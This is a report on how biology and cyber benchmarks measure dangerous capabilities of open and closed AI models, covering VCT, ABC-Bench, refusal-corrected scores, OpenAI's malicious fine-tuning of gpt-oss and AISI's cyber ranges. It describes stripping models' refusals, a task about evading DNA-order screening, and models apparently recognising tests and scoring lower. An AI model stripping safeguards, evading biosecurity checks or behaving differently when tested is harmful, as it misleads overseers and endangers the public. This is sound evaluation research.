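Ho and Berg count LAB-Bench among the tests that models have largely saturated, but the result depends on the format. OpenAI uses a version of ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench, without answer options. GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, scored 43.8% on that version, compared with 54% for experts.

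The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder. SecureBio, an American biosecurity research organisation, published it in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the web. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and lists possible explanations, and the test-taker must select every correct one and no others. Someone guessing on a question with five statements would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting it right.

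Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, did better than 94% of the experts, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and did better than every expert, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done.

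Reflection AI's open model Beam also scored 52.0%, but on the version without images, so the scores don't show that the two models are equally good. SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and human pathogens have no images and allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the first and 64.7% on the second, and the best open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored 59.3% and 61.0%. The question sets may have differed slightly, but the leading open models of 2026 seem to be close to the closed ones in this field.

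### Design on a computer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models acting as agents can produce designs that work, which is harder than answering questions about them. The agents have programming tools and, for some of the three tasks, access to the web. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could buy and join into a longer sequence. Screening Evasion tests whether the agent can design a DNA order that suppliers' checks would miss. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

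A program checks each answer against fixed criteria and gives partial credit. The experts had doctorates in biology or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. The average scores in the table exclude attempts that a model refused. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 are open-weights models.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
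|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | refused all | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |

Every model that answered did better than the median expert. The models were weakest at Screening Evasion, which has no published method to follow. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are better at applying established methods than at solving new problems.

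Comparing the models with the experts' average scores exaggerates the models' lead. Kimi K2.5 scored more than twice the expert average on Fragment Design but was at the 58th percentile, so about five of the twelve experts did at least as well. Some of the other experts lost marks through programming errors. Liu and colleagues note that a biologist would normally design DNA with dedicated software rather than write a program, and think early feedback would have raised the experts' scores. An attacker with the same software would also need the model less.

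Liu and colleagues also tested one task in a laboratory. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions for a commercial DNA-assembly kit, photographs of the laboratory's robot, and the locations of the materials. The model wrote the robot's program, and a person ran it and passed back any error messages until the program worked. All three attempts produced the right DNA.

This is the only one of these results that involves physical work, and the robot did most of the handling. Three successes in three attempts is a small sample. A method that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty. But in the Massachusetts trial, novices with models did no better at assembling DNA than novices without them, and a robot would remove some of the steps at which a novice can fail. The user would still have to get a robot, set it up and choose the right DNA,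 which the kit determined here.

### When a model refuses

GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, so the table can't show how well it would have done. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, a capable model that refuses gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge to answer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones from the same company because of added safeguards.

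SecureBio therefore also reports a refusal-corrected score, which leaves out refused attempts and averages the rest. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and scores s on the others, then

score with refusals counted as wrong = (1 − r) × s

refusal-corrected score = s

Correcting a score for refusals assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Those questions might be harder, or only more dangerous. Without that assumption, a model with refusal rate r and corrected score s could have scored anywhere from (1 − r)s to (1 − r)s + r if it had answered everything. With 5% refusals and a corrected score of 40%, that range is 38% to 43%, which is narrow enough to be useful. With 90% refusals and a corrected score of 70%, it is 7% to 97%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens, so its high corrected score is very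 weak evidence of how it would have done on the questions it refused.

It can also be unclear what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help with a task and then did part of it anyway. On a set of tasks involving protein-design software, SecureBio left such runs out of the corrected score even when the answer earned marks. The corrected score can therefore omit help that a user would have received.

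The uncorrected score better reflects what an ordinary user gets from a company's service, but the corrected score usually matters more for an open-weights model, because a downloader may be able to remove the refusals. SecureBio also separates refusals by the model from blocks by the company's content filter, which a downloaded model doesn't have. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of designing mutations with software, reports results both with refusals penalised and with valid responses only. On ABC-Bench, the choice of score made little difference for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, which refused few requests or none.

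### Which questions still tell models apart

An average score also doesn't show which questions a model got right. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, August 2026) examines what models can do now that they could not do before. The study uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In a common version of the theory, the chance of a correct answer follows the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI's index uses for whole benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, researchers can add a third number for guessing, as the Stanford AIMS Lab does in its textbook on measuring AI.

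A question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2 clearly separates a model with an ability of −1, which has a 12% chance of getting it right, from a model with an ability of 1, which has an 88% chance. But it is useless for comparing models with abilities of 3 and 4, because both get it right more than 99% of the time. A question with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.3 would hardly separate even the two weaker models, whose chances would be 43% and 57%. If strong models do worse on a question than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong.

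Many questions add little information beyond what a few good ones provide. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used item response theory to analyze 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could predict performance from 1% to 3% of the questions.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that some still distinguish between the best models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

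An overall score can make large gains on hard questions look small. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, which both an old and a new model answer correctly, and 20 hard ones. The old model answers 2 of the hard questions correctly and the new model answers 10. The total rises only from 82% to 90%, although the new model answers five times as many hard questions correctly.

If the recent gains are in hard tasks, a model at GPT-4's level probably lacks much of what makes the newest models worrying, and their results should not be used as evidence that it is dangerous. But the link between these tasks and real risk is still unproven. Item response theory measures how difficult a question is for models, and a question can be difficult just because it is obscure. To learn whether the hard questions matter, researchers would have to check whether models that answer them also help people more in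 a laboratory.

### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg published a review of companies' tests a month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. They concluded that the tests did not give strong evidence that models could help amateurs build biological weapons.

Ho and Berg first objected to the public benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had largely saturated all of these benchmarks except VCT. Ho and Berg considered low scores a good sign that a model adds little risk, but found high scores very hard to interpret.

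The other tests were even harder to assess, because the companies described them so briefly. For example, Anthropic set a threshold in its planning trial of five times the internet-only result, which it gave as 25%. That puts the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic did not say whether scores could go above 100%. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed marking scheme might help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores would not. Companies also have an incentive to test too little. At the time, Ho and Berg knew of no published biological tests by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the last three had released many open models.

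Ho and Berg's remaining objection was that none of the tests measured the physical obstacles. An attacker has to get a laboratory and materials without anyone noticing, and needs manual skill.

Independent evaluators can address part of the complaint about secrecy. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, for example, is much more detailed than the descriptions that Ho and Berg criticised. Open-weights models make independent testing easier because outsiders don't need the developer's permission. But more detail doesn't settle what a result means. Drawing on their own evaluations, Paskov, Lee and colleagues argue in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026) that choices in defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting a test all affect what its results imply about risk.

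Each task in ABC-Bench, a test written to assess biological risk, is a programming problem, so a high score shows that an agent can write the code but not that it could find materials or spot a failed experiment.

Evaluators also have to decide what kind of attacker they are concerned with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably interpret a result without knowing this. A model that finds errors in protocols may help a trained virologist but be useless to someone with no laboratory experience.

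A newer problem is that models sometimes recognise they are being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests this could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than expected in an uplift trial. If so, a low score would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

### Can tacit knowledge be put into words?

Ho and Berg do not fully accept the sceptics' case about physical obstacles. They distinguish physical skill, such as handling cells without contaminating them, from other kinds of tacit knowledge, such as knowing which of several likely mistakes to check first. VCT covers some of the second kind, so they think sceptics should worry somewhat more when models do well on it. They add that virologists don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory.

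Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in a 2025 RAND paper, summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), that people can break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities and put the guidance for each into words, so a language model could supply it. They say companies have underestimated the risk by assuming that amateurs will fail without unwritten know-how. They claim that the leading models of late 2024 could already give meaningful help.

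Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway. He had no real scientific training but taught himself enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb, and solved practical problems as they came up. They consider this work more complex than the handling of cells and DNA needed to work with animal viruses.

The example is good evidence that a determined person can learn difficult practical work from text, but weaker evidence about language models, because Breivik did not have one. If the internet was enough for him, the obstacle was lower than people had assumed, but a model may also have less room to help. He is also a single case, remembered because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up.

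Beginners also have to apply the advice a model gives them. A model can say that healthy cells should look flat and evenly spread, but a beginner still has to look down a microscope and decide whether these ones do. In the Massachusetts trial, participants could ask the models for as much advice as they wanted, and the gains were still small. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of Brent and McKelvey's claim. However, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, and eight weeks is short compared with the months a motivated person might spend.

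### Beating virologists without helping novices

The participants with models in that trial could use o3, which had done better than 94% of expert virologists on VCT, yet they were no more likely to complete the core tasks than the participants without models. Any account of what these tests measure has to explain both results.

Much of the explanation lies in the experts' score. Suppose that 22.1% were an expert's chance of getting a step right at work. The chance of getting five independent steps right in a row would be

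0.221^5 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 1,900, and virology laboratories would never finish anything. Experts do much better at work because most steps are routine for them, and because they can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague. VCT leaves out the routine steps, since its authors wanted questions that specialists would find hard. A model can therefore beat virologists on the test without being better at the ordinary steps, where a virologist is nearly always right and a novice often isn't.

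Before a VCT question reaches the model, a virologist has also done part of the work by noticing the problem, deciding which details matter and describing them accurately. A novice might type "my cells died" and leave out the detail that would have identified the cause, or might not notice anything wrong until the experiment failed a week later.

The answers also have to be good enough for someone who can't check them. GPT-5.5 got 48% of the questions wrong. Some of those answers would still have been useful, because an answer that misses one correct statement is marked wrong, but a novice has little way of telling good advice from bad.

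*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that models help more with information and design than with the whole process. They provide a lot of information, and tests of this are saturated. Their help with design is substantial and still growing. Measured uplift for the whole process is low and uncertain, and has not risen steadily from one model to the next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measurements of information search, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, and warns against comparing uplift figures from written tests with figures from laboratories.

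So an expert-level score on VCT is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous in the hands of novices, but it is a good reason for extra caution and for running a trial. Ho and Berg took a similar view of Claude Opus 4, and thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards because it could not rule the danger out. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse the right biology questions, points out that trials are too slow and expensive to run for every model. Developers will therefore often have to decide from written tests alone.

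A model's VCT score may be a better guide to how much it helps people with laboratory training, because most of the reasons the score overstates the help to a novice apply much less to them.

### What low scores at GPT-4's level can rule out

Low scores are more useful than high ones, because a model that can't work out why an experiment failed, even when an expert has described the problem, is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult project. Ho and Berg report that models mostly scored below experts on the public biology benchmarks in early 2023, when GPT-4 came out. This is consistent with the small effects in the planning trials with models of that generation.

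A poor WMDP score is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the model may lack facts that the user can find with a search engine. A poor VCT score is stronger evidence, because searching the web helps much less with VCT questions.

The evidence about GPT-4 itself is also fairly indirect. GPT-4 is older than WMDP, LAB-Bench, VCT and ABC-Bench, and "mostly below experts" allows for exceptions. The open models in the ABC-Bench table are much stronger than GPT-4, so their scores can't show how well GPT-4 would do.

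A low score for the original GPT-4 also doesn't show that every open model called GPT-4-class is safe. Even Meta's Code World Model, built for programming, scored slightly above the experts on the text version of VCT. A newer model may match GPT-4 on general knowledge and still be better at troubleshooting. Testing Llama 3.1 405B or Phi-4 on VCT, with refusals accounted for, would cost far less than a laboratory trial and would be better evidence about those models than GPT-4's release date.

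## What fine-tuning and tools add to a released model

Testing Llama 3.1 405B on VCT would measure its performance with the weights Meta released and the instructions and tools the evaluator chose. Other people can change all of these. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training, and developers seldom try everything before they publish a score. Unless contamination has inflated it, the published score is therefore a lower bound on what others can get from the same weights.

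A released model can be more capable than its benchmark score indicates for several reasons, and an evaluator has to measure the effect of each separately. Refusals hide abilities that the model already has. Further training may add new ones. Web search, other software and longer computation can improve its answers without changing the weights, and people can add them years after the release.

### What refusals hide

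Anyone with modest skills and money can remove an open model's refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. In a 2026 interview, Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said a recent study by her team found that several open models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

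Guerra gave no scores or costs, so it is hard to say how close "comparable" is. She also described getting information out of a model as one small step towards an attack. Her finding is a good reason to assume that a determined user of an open model will face no refusals, but it does not show how much the answers would help.

How much of a model's ability is hidden by refusals varies from model to model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of the prompts about dangerous biology, while the most cautious closed model refused almost all of them. (Beam's refusal rate of about 65% came from a different set of requests, Reflection AI's own.) The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of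 the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. When a model refuses so rarely, counting refusals as wrong answers barely lowers its score.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous capabilities grew with model size, presumably because very small models have little dangerous knowledge for refusals to conceal.

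Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Concordia AI and Z.ai warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that training a model further on ordinary, harmless data can erode its refusals. A company that adapts an open model for customer service may therefore publish a version with weaker safeguards without knowing it.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

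The assumed adversary understands machine learning, has good software for training models, can collect specialist data, and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. This adversary could improve gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch.

OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers would have. However, Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and other approaches might have achieved more. The study is therefore a serious estimate of the worst case, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what attackers could achieve.

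For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. They then compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Human reference | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
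|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80%, experts' most common answers | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (short answers) | 54%, 80th percentile of experts | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly above all three |

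For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, biologists with doctorates wrote down protocols they had used that were not online, and wrote questions about what would happen if someone did a step wrong. This makes contamination unlikely, and the questions are closer to real laboratory problems than those in ProtocolQA. The unaltered gpt-oss also beat the three open models on this test, so gpt-oss's lead did not come from the malicious fine-tuning.

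Scores changed most on the written questions about threats, which the released version had refused to answer. On ProtocolQA, the model still scored below the experts after training on similar material. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web search, so someone could get much of the gain without a million-dollar budget.

SecureBio ran four more tests, including VCT. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. OpenAI's summary that the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 is right for OpenAI's own tests but not for SecureBio's.

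How reassuring this is depends on how dangerous o3 was. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, but METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert reference on three of OpenAI's four main biology tests at the time, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also treated another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI judged the altered gpt-oss to be below the High threshold, but it was probably not far below.

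### Why hacking scores barely moved

To improve the model's hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They tested it on harder, professional-level puzzles and on five small practice networks. Its score on the puzzles rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. On the practice networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless given hints.

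The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so refusals had not hidden any of its ability. Web search also helped little. The trained model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model usually failed because it ran commands that took too long, misused its tools, or abandoned promising approaches, not because of anything specific to security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks, so a little more training on hacking puzzles could not fix much.

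This explanation also means that the result may not apply to models that have had little of that general training, since they may have much more to gain.

### Longer computation

Someone who can't train a model can still sample many answers from it and take a majority vote, but this didn't help gpt-oss with biology questions. Voting helps only on questions where the right answer is already the model's most common one. Suppose that on each question in half of a test, a model gives the right answer 70% of the time, and on each question in the other half, it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Its average score is 50%. With enough votes, it will get the first half right and the second half wrong, so it will still score 50%.

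Repeated attempts work better when success is obvious, as it usually is in hacking. An attacker doesn't need the most common answer if one attempt in a hundred works and the program visibly breaks. Wallace and colleagues describe the chance of at least one success in k tries as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. When α is 1, the tries are independent. A smaller α means that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. With a p of 5%, an attacker would need about 27 independent tries for a 75% chance of success. If α were 0.5, the attacker would need about 730.

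From gpt-oss's results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. That many tries may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computers. It is much less practical against a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts would attract attention, or in a biology laboratory, where each attempt can take days.

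As computing gets cheaper, an attacker can afford more tries, so a model's practical hacking ability can rise after release even if nobody improves the weights or the tools.

### The other open models did not get the same treatment

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to existing risk, because other open models did about as well on most of the biology tests. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst-case capabilities of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, because they did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss.

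OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models. Fine-tuning them would probably have raised their scores and reduced gpt-oss's lead, so the omission makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more cautious. A fairer comparison uses the released gpt-oss without web search, and on most tests at least one of the other models was already at or near its level.

The omission matters much more for judging how dangerous the other models are. OpenAI measured the marginal risk of its own release against models whose worst case nobody had measured, so the study can't show that an altered Kimi K2 would be less capable than an altered gpt-oss. Kimi K2 might well be more capable, because it is far larger and probably stores more facts.

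### METR's review

METR reviewed an early version of OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, of which it considered six urgent. It asked OpenAI to:

- check that its ProtocolQA results were sound;
- train the model on material more like ProtocolQA;
- show how scores changed with more computation;
- describe the assumed attacker's money, skills and data more clearly;
- separate refusals from real failures;
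- say what result would make a model High.

The first request revealed that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added the protocols with deliberate errors to its training material. OpenAI showed the effect of more computation for only one of its biology tests.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, although METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did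 not change.

OpenAI did not fully meet one request, which was for clear criteria. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that malicious fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's scores, but not how much higher the scores would have had to be for OpenAI to stop the release.

METR also notes a gap in OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker. A biology start-up might spend far more than OpenAI's imagined adversary on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research, then publish the new weights, which an attacker could download free. OpenAI had ruled this case out of scope, but it seems more likely than a criminal group spending a million dollars on training. Concordia AI and Z.ai expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning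 them takes substantial computing power and skill. This view has the same problem, since, as they note, one altered version can spread to many users, most of whom would need only enough hardware to run it.

### Few developers test altered models this way

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that current testing practices, designed largely for closed models, miss risks specific to open ones. They proposed four standards for evaluating open models and applied them to 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

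A developer might have run good tests without publishing them, but users and governments can't rely on results they haven't seen. For most open models, the published evidence falls short of what Paskov and colleagues think the risks require. Meta's decision not to fine-tune Code World Model maliciously was therefore probably closer to normal practice than OpenAI's study.

### What people could add to a model from 2024

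Later training can add a great deal to a GPT-4-class model. DeepSeek produced R1 by training V3's underlying model to reason at length, and R1 scores 6.8 points higher than V3 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek then used R1's answers to train several smaller models that other companies had already released, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024. Meta had reported a score of 50.5% on GPQA Diamond for the original model, and DeepSeek reported 65.2% for the retrained version. Some of that gain comes from writing much longer answers, and the two companies may have run the test differently, but differences in testing alone can't explain a gain of nearly 15 points.

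These gains are much larger than those OpenAI got in hacking. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 came out before developers of open models commonly trained them to reason at length, whereas gpt-oss had that training before its release. A 2024 model's published scores may therefore be further below what others can get from it than a newer model's scores are.

Tools could also improve a released model's performance, though the evidence comes from newer models. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested four open models on drawing conclusions from health research. All four scored higher with tools, and GLM-5.2 gained the most (0.171 on a scale from 0 to 1). Scores were lower in a "clean-room" version of the test, so the ordinary version probably overstates how much tools improve a model's reasoning. The four models were trained for long tasks with tools, and a model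 from 2024 would probably use the same tools less well.

Specialised software may matter more than search. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents built on language models can take the first steps in using biological software, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. If an old model can operate such a program at all, improvements to the program will extend what the model can do. But Lee and colleagues tested only initial interactions, and they recommend further testing of whether agents can produce designs. Even gpt-oss often failed at hacking because it handled ordinary tools badly, and a model from 2024 is unlikely to be more reliable.

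### When an attacker would choose a newer model

An attacker who can improve an old model can usually download a better one for less effort. If further training raised Llama 3.1 405B's index score by as much as R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3, the new score would be

129.1 + 6.8 = 135.9

That score is still below the 140.8 of gpt-oss-120b, which needs much less hardware, and nearly 16 points below that of Kimi K2.6. Most tools that help the old model would also help the new ones.

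An attacker rarely has reason to stay with an older model to avoid refusals, since some of the newest models, such as GLM-5.2, seem to refuse very little. Limited hardware isn't much of a reason to stay with one either. Someone with a single gaming card can't run Kimi K3 but can run gpt-oss-20b, which scores far higher than GPT-4 on GPQA.

An older model could still be the better choice for an attacker if the developers of newer ones had thoroughly filtered dangerous material out of their training data, because adding the missing knowledge might be harder than teaching an old model to reason. It could also be the better choice if somebody had already trained it for the attacker's purpose and shared it. A specialised version of Llama 3.1 405B could be more useful for one task than a newer general model, and the scores Meta published in 2024 would not reflect this.

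### What to add to a benchmark score

Anyone who cites a benchmark score as evidence that an open model is safe should at least report a second score with refusals removed. The evaluator should also give the model the tools an attacker would probably use, have somebody train it further on the dangerous subject, and state how much money and expertise this took. The training material must not include the final test questions, and the evaluator should block websites that contain the answers, as OpenAI did for its hacking puzzles.

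A single score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether more effort would have raised it. If the score levelled off after a tenth of the budget was spent, an attacker with somewhat more money probably wouldn't get much further. If it was still rising when the money ran out, the evaluator has only found a higher lower bound on what the model can do.

The evaluator then needs a threshold, set in advance and published, to compare with the highest score. In OpenAI's hacking tests, none of the methods used beyond the main training added more than four percentage points. Gains of that size would matter if the model were three points below the threshold, but not if it were 20 points below. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend setting the levels that trigger further evaluation more cautiously for open models, because the developer can't restrict access after release. Measured gains from elicitation would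 be a better basis than a guess for the size of the extra margin for open models.

Few people will spend a million dollars retraining a model from 2024 to see how dangerous it could become, but they can use a stronger open model as a stand-in. If gpt-oss-120b gives novices little help after malicious fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 405B would probably also give them little help after similar treatment. This inference is weakest for factual knowledge, because Llama is more than three times as large and OpenAI filtered biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data. Evaluators could check this by comparing the two models' knowledge of hazardous facts with refusals removed.

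## Cyber attack

Evaluators of cyber risk can let the model attempt an attack, whereas evaluators of biological risk have to guess how well a written answer would carry over to a laboratory. They give the model a goal and connect it to a simulated network through a program that relays its commands to the machines and returns their output. The attempt succeeds if the model obtains something it could only have got by breaking in, such as an administrator's password, so no expert has to judge whether the model's advice would have helped somebody.

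Cyber benchmarks often use real software. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code on web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. It can earn marks for 16 milestones, from crashing the engine to making it run any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the last milestone has done what a criminal would have to do at that stage of a real attack, although a criminal would also need victims who had not installed the patch. A high score on ExploitBench is therefore much stronger evidence of danger than a high score on a biology test such as VCT.

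### What simulated networks leave out

Most real attacks take many steps. To test whether a model can carry out the steps in sequence, evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

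The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in several ways, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately left a route through it. The range has no defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

Alarms could make a big difference over 32 steps. Suppose a model can complete every step, but defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one and stop the attack when they do. The chance that the attack succeeds is then

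0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

or 19%. If the defenders notice each step with a 20% chance, fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route and uses endpoint protection (software that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's tests that July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. So even an excellent result on The Last Ones is poor evidence that a model could break into a well-protected network.

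Zero Energy also had no security team. AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results show that automated defences alone may not stop the strongest closed models, but not how those models would do against people watching the network.

### GPT-4-class models as attackers

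In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether models could exploit publicly known software flaws. GPT-4 exploited most of them when given their published descriptions, but very few without. The open models they tested exploited none.

At the time, people could read this result as good news about open models, but it was also a warning. It suggested that an open model as capable as GPT-4 might succeed too, and Meta released one within months. The open models in the test were far weaker than GPT-4, so the result could not show how capable a model had to be to succeed. The published descriptions also provided much of what the attacks required, and a skilled attacker could have used them without a model.

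When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it reported a trial with its own staff, some experienced in hacking and some not. They attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Meta found no significant improvement from the model in either group.

Everyone did the first challenge without the model, so practice should have made the model look more useful than it was. That makes the result somewhat more reassuring. But if the second challenge was harder than Meta thought, the trial could have missed a real gain. The trial also tested the model as an assistant to a person, whereas Fang's models worked alone. Meta's result suggests that GPT-4-class open models give little help to people who already have a search engine, and Fang's suggests that they have some ability to exploit simple, well-described flaws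 automatically.

AISI's records from the period suggest limited ability. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts leading models' success rate on "apprentice" tasks, which call for roughly one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, at under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows that GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, stops making progress early on The Last Ones. A GPT-4-class model acting alone would probably not get far into even an undefended company network, though better tools than AISI's might take it further.

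### How far open models trail

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding flaws in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited apprentices, 19 practitioners and 8 experts. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

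GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release.

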